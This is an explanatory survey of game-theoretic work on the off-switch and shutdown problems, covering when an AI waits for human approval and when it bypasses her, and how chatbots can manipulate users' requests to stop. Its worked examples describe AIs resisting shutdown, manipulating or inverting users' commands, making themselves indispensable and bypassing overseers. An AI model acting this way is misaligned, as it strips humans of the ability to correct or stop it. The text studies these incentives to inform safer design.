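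An AI that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her. If it is sure that U is 10, acting is worth 10, but waiting is worth 10 only if she is sure to approve. Any chance that she would wrongly stop the action gives the AI a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for such an AI, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. They regard this certainty as usual for AI agents, which take their objective for granted.

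A rational human also gives the AI a reason not to interfere with her judgement. If the AI persuaded her to approve half of the bad actions as well as all the good ones, the value of waiting would fall by 2, from 6 to 6 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. The agent with the shutdown button would have gained from the same change, because its own objective made shutdown worth less than finishing the task.

### A human who makes mistakes

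Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The AI's best guess is that the action is good, and this guess is wrong with probability 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as they are here, the AI should wait exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than the AI's own guess.

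| Human | Value of waiting | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coin that approves half of the time | 1 | Act |
| Rational | 6 | Wait |
| Errs 10% of the time | 5 | Wait |
| Errs 40% of the time | 2 | Act or wait |
| Errs 50% of the time | 1 | Act |

Real people may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. A cautious human who stops every bad action and half of the good ones makes waiting worth 3, and a lenient one who approves every good action and half of the bad ones makes it worth 4. The AI should wait for either. If the cautious human stopped 70% of the good actions, waiting would be worth only 1.8, so the AI should act.

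People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A softmax human picks better options more often but not always, and a parameter β measures how random she is. She approves the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

As β approaches 0, she becomes rational, and as β grows, she becomes closer to equally likely to choose either option. With β = 10, she makes the wrong choice about 27% of the time in the example, so waiting is worth about 3.3. Waiting remains the best choice until β reaches about 24.7, where her error rate is 40%.

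Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the other side of this trade-off with a self-driving car that takes a lone toddler to preschool. They consider it irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

For an AI whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

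Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is the benefit from the link between her decisions and the action's value. The second term is the loss the AI would expect if something random, such as lightning, overruled it as often as she does. Waiting can be strictly better than both alternatives only if approval becomes more likely, on average, as U rises.

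This formula leaves open how irrational a softmax human can be before the AI stops waiting, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the boundary for a few cases. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found it exactly. With a normal belief, waiting is at least as good as both alternatives if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

Their proof needs only the case where μ is positive or zero, because the situation is symmetric. In that case acting is the better alternative, so Δ = −E[U / (1 + exp(U/β))]. The expression inside the expectation is the product of two factors:

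exp(−U/2β) × U / (exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β)).

Multiplying a normal density by the first factor gives, up to a positive constant, another normal density with the same variance and mean μ − σ²/(2β). The second factor is an odd function of U, so its average under the new density is zero if the new mean is zero and otherwise has the same sign as the new mean. Δ is therefore negative exactly when μ exceeds σ²/(2β).

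In the example, U has a mean of 2 and a variance of 96. If the belief were normal with the same mean and variance, waiting would be optimal up to β = 96/4 = 24, close to the 24.7 found for the two-valued belief.

Making the AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants can leave the human worse off, because greater uncertainty makes the AI more willing to wait even when acting would be better. Suppose that the action is good with probability 0.9 and the human errs 30% of the time. Acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 10 × (0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 6. If the designer programs the AI to believe that the probability is only 0.6, it expects 2 from acting and 3 from waiting, so it waits and the human gets 2 less on average than if it had acted. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the AI's uncertainty in a modified game, they found that the human benefited most when that uncertainty matched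 the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty reduced her payoff more when the AI had more actions to choose from.

They also point out that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information in this game. If the AI could disable the switch, run a reliable test of the action and then decide, it would get 6. It would prefer this to waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time, which would get it only 5.

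### The human as a player

None of these calculations required the modeller to solve for the human's policy given the AI's. Agrawal and colleagues state that the AI is the only decision-maker in their analysis of the single-AI game. An influence diagram could represent the human as a chance node with an arrow from the action's value.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model the human as a full player. They object that the original analysis is not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes that players are rational and the human in the original analysis may not be. They also consider normal beliefs and softmax errors unrealistic in many cases. They instead keep the human rational but make her utility function random. She usually has her true utility function, but sometimes she has its negative and prefers whichever option is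 worse for her.

"Nature" is the game theorist's name for a source of chance moves. The game then runs as follows:

1. Nature chooses the value of the action, U.
2. Nature gives the human either her true utility function or its negative.
3. The AI, which has seen neither of these moves, acts, waits or switches itself off.
4. If the AI has waited, the human approves the action or switches the AI off, whichever gives her more utility by the function she has been dealt.

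With only two options, picking the worse one is the same as maximising the negative of one's utility. A human who errs with probability e therefore makes the same decisions as a rational player who has the reversed function with probability e. Wängberg and colleagues then group the possible values of U by sign, which leaves four subgames. In the example they are:

| Value of the action | Human's utility function | Probability | Her decision if the AI waits | True utility |
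|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | True | 0.6(1 − e) | Approve | 10 |
| 10 | Reversed | 0.6e | Stop | 0 |
| −10 | True | 0.4(1 − e) | Stop | 0 |
| −10 | Reversed | 0.4e | Approve | −10 |

The expected true utility is 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, the same as when her decisions followed a fixed rule.

For the general case, let q be the probability that the action is good, g its average value if it is good, and b its average value if it is bad (a negative number). Let r₊ be the probability that she has her true utility function when the action is good, and r₋ the same probability when it is bad. Acting is worth qg + (1 − q)b. If the AI waits, the action goes ahead in only two of the subgames, so waiting is worth

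q r₊ g + (1 − q)(1 − r₋) b.

The main theorem of Wängberg and colleagues has a misprint in its last term. The factor r₋ should be 1 − r₋, the probability of a mistake about a bad action, as it is in their proof. With the printed version, waiting in the example would be worth 6(1 − e) − 4(1 − e) = 2(1 − e), the same as waiting for a coin that approves with probability 1 − e. This value never exceeds 2, so even a human who never erred would give the AI no reason to wait, contrary to the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

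A corollary about when the AI should act instead of waiting also needs correcting. As printed, its condition requires the sum of two terms to be positive when neither term can be. The correct condition follows from subtracting the value of waiting from the value of acting:

q(1 − r₊)g + (1 − q) r₋ b > 0.

The first term is what the AI gains by avoiding her mistaken stops, and the second is what it loses by missing her correct ones. In the example, the condition becomes 6e − 4(1 − e) > 0, so the AI acts if e is above 0.4.

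Wängberg and colleagues say that the AI's best choice depends on only five quantities: q, g, b, r₊ and r₋. This is true if the human's chance of erring depends only on whether the action is good or bad, but a softmax human is also less likely to err when more is at stake. Suppose that good actions are equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and that she wrongly stops half of the first kind and none of the second. She errs on a quarter of good actions, whose average value is 10, so the formula puts their contribution to the value of waiting at 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 = 4.5. The true figure is 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 19) = 5.85, because the good actions she stops are the least valuable ones. The formula therefore undervalues waiting for such a human.

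### Why solving for her policy changes nothing

Modelling the human as a fixed rule or as a player gives the same result because she moves last and knows what the action is worth. Approving gives her U and stopping gives her 0, regardless of how often the AI waits, which actions it would have taken without asking, or why it asked this time. Her best policy is therefore the same whatever policy the AI adopts. If the AI does not wait, her decision has no effect.

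A modeller can solve for this policy once and write it into a chance node, even if the human makes random errors. Wängberg and colleagues put the randomness in the human's utility function instead of in her decision, but the AI sees neither before it chooses and faces the same probabilities in both cases.

The factory manager's best policy did change with the AI's policy, because she did not know whether the schedule was good. The off-switch game makes the strong assumption that the human knows U. If the human had to guess the action's value, the AI's request for approval might be evidence about it, and how to interpret that evidence would depend on the AI's policy. *The Oversight Game* notes that later work has found that private information can lead even an AI that shares the human's aims to resist shutdown.

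### An erring human as a utility minimiser

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling a human who is not fully rational as someone who minimises her own utility. They find this "counterintuitive" and consider the setting artificial. In their own signalling game, the human chooses according to her utilities plus random noise, so she is most likely to err when two options are nearly equal in utility.

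The objection does not affect the result in the example. The human has two options, and the AI needs to know only the probability that she mistakenly chooses the worse one, not why she does.

An error-prone human and a player with the reversed utility function would behave differently in a larger model. Given actions worth 10, 9 and −10, a tired or hurried human might well settle for 9, but the reversed player would always choose −10. If they could send the AI messages before it chose, an error-prone human might describe her wishes badly, while a player who wanted the worst outcome would have a reason to mislead the AI about those wishes.

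The reversed utility function also makes it harder to judge whether the human is better off. When she approves an action worth −10, the player in the model gains 10 under the reversed function, but the person that player represents loses 10. A modeller who added up the player's payoffs would count her most harmful mistakes as successes, so he has to evaluate outcomes by her true utility function, as in the table of subgames.

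### When the AI is wrong about the human or the action

Treating the human as a player does not protect her if the AI has false beliefs about her. If she never errs but the AI thinks she errs half the time, it expects only 1 from waiting, so it acts and gets 2 instead of 6. If the AI instead trusts a human who errs half the time, it waits and gets 1 instead of 2.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this problem in a setting where the human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot does not know how much she cares about different features of the outcomes, and it learns this from her orders. She is a softmax human who knows her own preferences, and her policy is fixed. Milli and colleagues note that methods that infer preferences from behaviour in this way usually assume that the person is unaware of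 the robot.

Milli and colleagues compare two robots. The optimal robot combines the human's orders with its prior beliefs about her preferences. The maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and adopts the preferences that make her orders most probable. They prove that a false belief about β can change the optimal robot's behaviour but never the maximum-likelihood robot's.

A single stop order is enough to see the difference. Let the robot's prior probability that an action is good be 0.9, with values of 10 and −10 as before, and let the human err 5% of the time. She orders the robot to stop. The probability that the action is good is now

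0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32,

so going ahead is worth about −3.6 and the robot should obey. If the robot believes that she errs 20% of the time, it puts this probability at about 0.69, expects to gain about 3.8 and disobeys. The maximum-likelihood robot compares only how probable the order would be for a good action and for a bad one. A stop is more probable for a bad action at any error rate below one half, so this robot obeys whichever rate it believes in. The price of this robustness is that it would also obey if she really did err 20% of the time, when disobeying would be better for her.

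Both robots can also make the more basic mistake of not knowing what she cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated maximum-likelihood robots that chose among ten actions. Robots that lacked some features relevant to her preferences obeyed her too little, and she could have been better off with a robot that followed every order. Robots that considered irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones obeyed her more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

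They also propose a check in which the robot obeys for an initial period and, for each order, works out which preferences would best explain that order alone. If the orders are often not the best choice even under those preferences, the robot is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a case that this check would miss. An AI's world model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the AI performs the bad one whenever it tries to perform that action. The human keeps ordering the good action, the AI's predictions appear perfect, and after the initial period the AI performs the bad action every time.

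*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* also gives an example of an error in the AI's objective. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the AI calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. With this error, both possible values, 2 and 54, are more than 1, so the AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

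The error and a θ of 1 coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so no human policy achieves a positive expected value. The AI is uncertain about her preferences, as the theorem requires, but a shutdown instruction after the risky action has begun doesn't help, because it still rates continuing above stopping for either value of θ. A wrong prior could have the same effect. In the off-switch game, an AI that gave no probability to U being negative would bypass any human who might stop it by mistake.

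If the designers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown instructions, the human can order the safe action first and then shut the AI down if it takes the risky one. Her payoff is then 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. However, the faulty AI may avoid situations where she can give the shutdown instruction, if it can. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* therefore recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, together with an AI that has no incentive to remove it even when other parts of its design are wrong.

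### Several AI systems and one human

An AI that would wait for the human if it were alone may bypass her when other AI systems are present. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, from 2025, had already extended the off-switch problem to several AI systems, whose deference depends partly on beliefs about the human's rationality. Agrawal and colleagues study two AIs that simultaneously choose whether to act, wait or switch off. Both AIs are players, so the modeller looks for an equilibrium between their policies. The human still follows a fixed softmax rule. She sees the true value of every outcome and chooses among those the AIs have left open.

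In their main example, each AI controls one advertising campaign and a marketing manager can stop both. Each AI believes that its own campaign would be worth 0.48 on average if it ran alone and that the other would be worth −0.48, each with a variance of 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The manager's β is 1.

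If the other AI switches off, each AI prefers to wait. The threshold is σ²/(2β) = 0.5, just above 0.48, and waiting is worth 0.49. But if the second AI launches its campaign without asking, the first expects −0.10 from launching its own, −0.18 from waiting and −0.48 from switching off, so it launches. If it waited, the manager might choose to run only the second campaign, which the first AI expects to be harmful. The second AI reasons in the same way about the first. In the only equilibrium where neither AI randomises, both bypass the manager.

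This result requires the manager to make mistakes. A perfectly rational manager who saw the true values would always pick the best of the remaining outcomes, so leaving her more options could never make an AI worse off.

The Gaussian threshold also explains the result when applied to what an AI's action adds, given what the other AI does. When the second campaign is already running, adding the first changes the total by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Under the first AI's beliefs, this change has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean exceeds the threshold, which is now only 0.16, so the first AI no longer waits.

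If the values of the two actions add up, each AI contributes the same amount whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that two AIs that would each wait alone then have an equilibrium in which both wait, and that this is the only equilibrium without randomisation if each strictly prefers waiting. A small departure from additivity can break this result. If running both actions brings an extra 0.15, an AI that expects 0.4 from its own action expects to add 0.55 when the other acts. That exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so it acts without asking the human, even though the extra benefit does not make her a worse judge.

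## A chatbot that can influence the request to stop

Unlike an AI system that waits for the human in the off-switch game, the AI systems that Carey and Everitt study can change what she decides. Their main example is a highly capable future chatbot, trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could shape the conversation so that she doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new chat window after she has asked.

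### Two decisions with a request in between

In what Carey and Everitt call a shutdown problem, the AI makes a first decision, the human makes a request, and the AI makes a second decision. A directed path runs through these three in order, then through a variable for whether the system has shut down, to the human's utility. Shutdown has its own variable because the AI's second decision may not determine it. The AI's first decision may have created subagents that keep running, or the human may shut the system down whatever the AI decides. A single exchange can also represent one moment in a longer interaction.

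The human's request is a chance node, so it can follow any policy, rational or not. This matters for the chatbot because a user it has persuaded may regularly choose what is worse for her, which even a softmax human does not do.

The example has six variables:

- L is the user's values. It is 1 if the conversation is good for her and 0 if it is bad, with equal probability, and the chatbot cannot see it.
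- M is the chatbot's first decision, which is 1 if it manipulates her and 0 if it doesn't.
- H is her request, which is 0 if she asks the chatbot to stop and 1 if she lets it go on.
- O is the chatbot's second decision, which is 0 to stop and 1 to go on.
- S is 0 if the chatbot has shut down and 1 if it is still running. Here S = O, so the chatbot can always stop if it chooses to.
- U is her utility, S(2L − 1). She gets 1 if a good conversation continues, −1 if a bad one continues, and 0 if the chatbot stops.

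Her request is H = M ⊕ L, where ⊕ means "exclusive or", so H equals L if the chatbot leaves her alone and 1 − L if it manipulates her. She therefore asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for her, unless she is being manipulated, in which case she asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is good.

Under the policy "respect and obey" (M = 0, O = H), bad conversations stop and good ones continue. Her expected utility is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. Under "manipulate and invert" (M = 1, O = 1 − H), the chatbot reverses her request and then does the opposite of what she asks. The two reversals cancel out, so the outcomes and her expected utility are the same as under "respect and obey". If the chatbot only reverses her request or only does the opposite of what she asks, it stops every good conversation and continues every bad one, and her expected utility is −½.

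### What the arrow into the request shows

If a modeller left out the arrow from M to H and assumed that users always ask for what is good for them, she would value "manipulate and obey" at ½, the same as "respect and obey", although its true value is −½. She couldn't detect the mistake from records of how often users ask to stop, because they ask half of the time whether or not the chatbot manipulates them.

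The arrow also means the chatbot could gain by influencing the user, although it doesn't with these numbers. Suppose the designers have forced the chatbot to obey, and its utility is 1 if the conversation continues and 0 if it stops. If it manipulates everyone, it keeps the unhappy half of its users and drives away the happy half, so its expected utility is ½ whether or not it manipulates them. If it could tell who wanted to leave and manipulate only those users, nobody would ask it to stop. Its expected utility would rise to 1, and the user's would fall from ½ to 0.

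Chatbots get this kind of information whenever a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps that offer friendship or emotional support. They had a language model play the user and end each conversation with a farewell. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that it had something to tell her. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, an effect explained by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

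These results are good evidence that a chatbot's words can affect whether a person leaves after she has decided to. They don't reveal L, so they can't show how many people stayed against their own interests. But the tactics made participants feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, which suggests at least some of them would rather have left.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

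Carey and Everitt call an AI's policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0, the neutral level. They find three conditions that guarantee this in any shutdown problem.

**Obedience** means that a request to stop always leads to shutdown:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Because obedience is defined using the intervention do(H = 0), it also covers requests that she would never make herself, such as one from a friend who picks up her phone.

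**Vigilance** means that she asks the AI to stop whenever she needs to. Write pa for everything her request depends on (the values of the parents of H), and U_{S=0} for the utility she would get if the AI shut down. She is vigilant if

E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa] implies H = 0.

She may also ask it to stop when she doesn't need to. A human who always asks is vigilant however little she knows.

**Caution** means that shutdown would not harm her on average:

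E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

A policy is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and the human is vigilant with probability 1. The proof that such a policy is beneficial takes three steps:

1. Suppose that in some situation pa, the outcome ahead of her is worse on average than shutdown. Because she is vigilant, she asks the AI to stop.
2. Because the AI is obedient, it shuts down. The outcome ahead of her is then shutdown itself, which cannot be worse than shutdown. There is therefore no such situation, and E[U | pa] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | pa] in every situation that can arise.
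3. Averaging over the situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution makes the right-hand side at least 0.

Carey and Everitt set the proof out a little differently. They add up the situations where the human should ask the AI to stop and those where she need not, without noting that the first group must be empty. The proof would still work if the AI obeyed only the requests she actually makes, which they call obedience "on distribution".

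Without caution, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a chatbot has become the user's only source of support, so that her utility is −3 if it stops and −2 if a bad conversation continues. A vigilant user lets the bad conversation continue, because −2 is better than −3. The chatbot would obey her if she asked it to stop, but her expected utility is ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½.

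The guarantee also requires the user to be vigilant with probability 1. If she forgets to stop 5% of the bad conversations, and each one she misses lowers her utility by 30, her expected utility under "respect and obey" is ½ − ½ × 0.05 × 30 = −0.25. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the requirement is strict and expect some existing methods for keeping humans informed not to meet it.

The three conditions still permit some manipulation. An AI could change the human's mood or preferences, or what she asks for on matters other than shutdown, if it did enough good to outweigh the harm. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An AI might even manipulate the human into being vigilant. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem also allows an AI to cause shutdown requests, though not to prevent them, because he sees no objection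 to an AI that encourages people to shut it down when its actions would be catastrophic.

### The same requests, vigilant or not

Carey and Everitt calculate the expected utility in the definition of vigilance under the AI's actual policy, "past and future". Whether a human is vigilant therefore depends on what the AI will do after her request, as well as on her own policy. Applying the definitions to the chatbot gives:

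| Chatbot's policy | User's expected utility | Obedient? | User vigilant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | ½ | Yes | Yes |
| Respect and invert | −½ | No | Yes |
| Manipulate and obey | −½ | Yes | Not in bad conversations |
| Manipulate and invert | ½ | No | Yes |

The last two rows are surprising. In both, the chatbot manipulates the user and she lets bad conversations go on. If the chatbot obeys her, the bad conversation continues and lowers her utility by 1, so she should have asked it to stop and she isn't vigilant. If it inverts her request, the bad conversation stops and the outcome is no worse than shutdown. She then counts as vigilant under the definition, even though she has seen the same things and made the same request in both cases. "Manipulate and invert" fails to be shutdown instructable only because it is disobedient.

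In a more ordinary case, without inverted commands, the chatbot respects and obeys its user, who asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is bad. An update then makes the chatbot pass on private details from any conversation that continues, which lowers the user's utility by 3. Good conversations are now worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her, but she doesn't know about the update, so she still lets them continue. She follows the same rule, H = L, but she is no longer vigilant, and her expected utility falls from ½ to −1.

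The theorem is still correct, because it assumes vigilance under the policy in question. But a modeller who has established that this user is vigilant under one AI policy has to check again for every other policy he compares, even though the chance node for her request never changes. Carey and Everitt accept that shutdown instructability is a joint property of the AI and a particular human. They also point out that a human who knows more about the AI's future policy can be vigilant with fewer requests to stop.

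If she were a player who knew the chatbot's policy, she would ask it to stop after the update in every conversation and get 0. More generally, a player who knows that an AI is obedient can always secure the shutdown outcome by asking for it. Her best response is therefore at least as good for her as shutdown in every situation, which makes her vigilant. Modelling the human this way guarantees vigilance, so the model cannot show how an AI might undermine it.

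### Changing her values and her requests separately

A human who is in control of an AI system should be able to change her mind. Carey and Everitt use this idea to define non-obstruction. The modeller replaces the human's utility function with another one, replaces the rule for her requests with another one, and checks whether

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]

holds in the new model. An AI's policy is non-obstructive for a list of such pairs if it passes the check for every pair on the list.

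Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every pair of changes that preserves vigilance. A pair preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant wherever she was vigilant before. The theorem does not involve caution, because the non-obstruction check compares the AI with shutdown instead of with 0. The chatbot that has made itself indispensable passes this check.

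"Manipulate and invert" does not pass. In the counterexample, the user comes to want only that the chatbot obey her, while her requests follow the same rule as before. If her new utility is 1 when S = H and −1 when S ≠ H, the chatbot always disobeys her and she gets −1, compared with an average of 0 from shutdown. A change in her behaviour alone would also be enough to make the policy fail. If she learned to resist the manipulation and asked for what she really wanted, the chatbot would still invert her requests, and her expected utility would be −½, while "respect and obey" would still give her ½.

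This explains why Carey and Everitt are not satisfied with a "shutdown aligned" AI, meaning one that shuts down whenever it should, regardless of what the human asks. The "manipulate and invert" policy meets that definition, but it works only if the chatbot is right about how its manipulation affects people. If the manipulation reverses the requests of a fraction r of users and leaves the rest unaffected, an average user's expected utility is r − ½, which is negative when r is less than ½.

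The definition of non-obstruction lets the modeller change the human's values and her requests separately. If a person came to dislike conversations that she used to enjoy, she would normally start asking the chatbot to stop them, but the definition doesn't require this. If the modeller reversed her values without changing her requests, even an obedient chatbot would be worth −½ to her. The theorem excludes this case because the change doesn't preserve vigilance, since she would let conversations continue that she ought to stop.

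Requiring the human to remain vigilant therefore restores part of the link between her values and her behaviour. The requirement excludes people who fail to ask when they should, but it allows people who make requests they would avoid if they knew the AI's policy. Carey and Everitt use such people to prove that a disobedient AI is obstructive. They find a situation in which the AI might ignore a request to stop, then change the human's behaviour so that she makes that request, and her utility so that she suffers a very large loss if the AI ignores it. A player with this utility function who knew the AI's policy would avoid the loss by not asking.

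### The user as a player

Suppose now that H is a decision node. The user knows whether the conversation is good for her, she knows the chatbot's policy, and she makes whichever request gives her the higher expected utility. Because she chooses H herself, the chatbot can no longer reverse it. (A modeller could keep the reversal as a distortion between the request she intends and the one she makes. She would then intend the opposite, and the results below would be the same.)

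| Chatbot's policy | Fixed human policy | Player who knows the chatbot's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | ½ | ½ |
| Respect and invert | −½ | ½ |
| Manipulate and obey | −½ | ½ |
| Manipulate and invert | ½ | ½ |
| Respect, then always continue | 0 | 0 |

The player's best response to an inverting chatbot is to invert her commands, saying "stop" when she wants the conversation to continue and letting it go on when she wants it to stop. In this model, a request is only a signal with two values, and it doesn't matter to her which value leads to which result. Inversion therefore doesn't lower her utility, although it lowers the utility of the user with the fixed policy by a whole unit.

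The user loses nothing if the chatbot merely reverses her commands, but other kinds of disobedience leave her worse off. A chatbot that always continues is worth only 0 to her, because her requests have no effect on it. She would also get 0 if the chatbot could manipulate her so that she no longer knew whether the conversation was good for her.

Modelling the user as a player also changes the result about non-obstruction. Under any utility function that depends only on whether the conversation is good and whether it continues, she can do at least as well as she would under shutdown, because one of her two requests always makes the inverting chatbot stop. The chatbot is disobedient but never obstructs her, and the equivalence that Carey and Everitt proved no longer holds. A user who cares about obedience itself is an exception, since an inverting chatbot gives her a utility of −1 whatever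 she asks.

A player's expected utility is therefore not a reliable measure of an AI's obedience. The modeller can test obedience directly with the intervention do(H = 0), which overrides the human's policy. The inverting chatbot fails this test because it continues when told to stop. It also disobeys the requests she makes under her own policy, since she tells it to stop in good conversations and it continues.

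The player is safe from inversion only because she knows about it. If she believes that the chatbot obeys when it inverts, she gets −½, just as the user with the fixed policy does. If she correctly believes that it inverts with probability p, her expected payoff is ½ − p from normal commands and p − ½ from inverted ones. The better of these is zero when p is ½, so a chatbot that unpredictably inverts half of the time is as useless to her as one that ignores her commands.

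### What each version is good for

The fixed human policy suits questions about users who haven't adapted to the AI. A designer can ask what the chatbot would do to people who don't notice its manipulation, or who type "stop" on the first day after an update and expect it to stop. The designer doesn't have to assume that these people are rational or know how the chatbot works. Modelling the human as a player suits questions about what happens once people have learned the chatbot's policy, including which requests they would still make and whether they would put up with it. Neither column of the table is right for users who are partway through learning. When an update turns an obeying chatbot into an inverting one, a user might start near −½ and approach ½ as she learns the new policy.

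A player can also reveal a motive that the fixed policy hides. Suppose that the chatbot respects and obeys but deletes the user's saved conversations when it shuts down, which costs her 2. A user with the fixed policy still asks it to stop every bad conversation. The chatbot's expected utility is ½, the same as without the deletion, while hers falls from ½ to ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½. This model shows that she is worse off but gives the chatbot no reason to delete anything. A player who knows about the deletion puts up with a bad conversation, since −1 is better than −2. She never asks the chatbot to stop, her expected utility is 0, and the chatbot's rises to 1. (Caution would rule this policy out, because shutdown costs her 2.)

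The diagram has no arrow from the chatbot's second decision back to her request, which comes earlier. The chatbot influences the request through what she knows about its rule for that decision. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) describes two effects of replacing part of an AI's environment with a strategic player. If the player is in equilibrium with the AI, fewer responses are possible, so the modeller may be able to rule out incentives that a single-agent diagram allows. But if the player observes the AI's policy and responds to it, the policies can affect each other along routes that the diagram doesn't show, and incentives may arise that the single-agent criterion had ruled out. He leaves a full analysis of the multi-agent case to future work.

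Carey also shows that the choice of decision nodes matters on the AI's side. A Q-learner is a program that estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If the modeller treats only the part that picks the action as the agent, its effect on the future state is a side effect and the incentive disappears. The program is physically the same in both cases, so the incentive's disappearance doesn't show that the system has become safer.

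Carey notes in his thesis's limitations that graphical criteria can address whether an incentive is present but not how strong it is. The chatbot's diagram has the same arrow from M to H whether manipulation reverses every request or one in a million. He adds that safety often depends on exactly how one variable responds to another, as his work on obedience, vigilance and caution had shown. He recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

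Carey's other main concern is whether anyone can apply these methods in practice. To stop a recommender system from manipulating its users, for example, designers need to know either how the system represents the effects of its manipulation or how users' preferences would develop without manipulation. He notes that most leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models when he was writing, and that data about users may be expensive. An AI that performs well in many environments may have learned much about causes, but designers cannot easily extract this knowledge from the millions of numbers that store it.

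The same difficulty affects the algorithm that Carey and Everitt propose. It maximises the AI's objective subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, so it is certain to produce a shutdown instructable policy if one exists. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could have the AI maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest some approximate substitutes: having other AI systems debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, training the AI to explain the consequences of its plans, and penalising it for doing things that are hard to undo.

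The algorithm also requires the probability that the human is vigilant under each policy the AI might adopt. If her policy is fixed, designers who knew her utility function could work this out from a single table of her requests. If she adapts to the AI, they need to know how she would respond to each policy, including untried ones. Carey lists among the open problems a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything she needs to know.

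## The file-deletion game: human and AI know different things

The human in the off-switch game knows what the AI's action is worth, so her best policy does not depend on the AI's. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and let the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They find that the AI may then do best by bypassing her, even if they share the same payoff and she is perfectly rational.

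### The rules

In the paper's main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI's deletion code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

The AI can run the code, drop it, or ask her. If it asks, she approves the code or stops it. They cannot exchange any other messages. Running the code pays:

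| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files. If the code is not run, the payoff is 0 in all four cases, whether the AI drops it or the human stops it. Asking carries no penalty, so code that the human approves has the same payoff as code that the AI runs without asking. The human and the AI receive the same payoff, so this is a common-payoff game.

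### Asking about modern code only

If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from a request. On version 1.0, approving is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 5 = −1, so she stops the code. On version 2.0, it is worth −½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 2, so she approves. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI can improve on this by running legacy code without asking. Legacy code then also runs on version 1.0, where she would have stopped it, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She has no reason to change her policy, because the AI now asks only about modern code, which she should approve on version 2.0 and stop on version 1.0.

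The AI bypasses the human when it has legacy code because her answers suit modern code. If it asked her about legacy code, she would stop it on the version where the code works and approve it on the version where the code fails.

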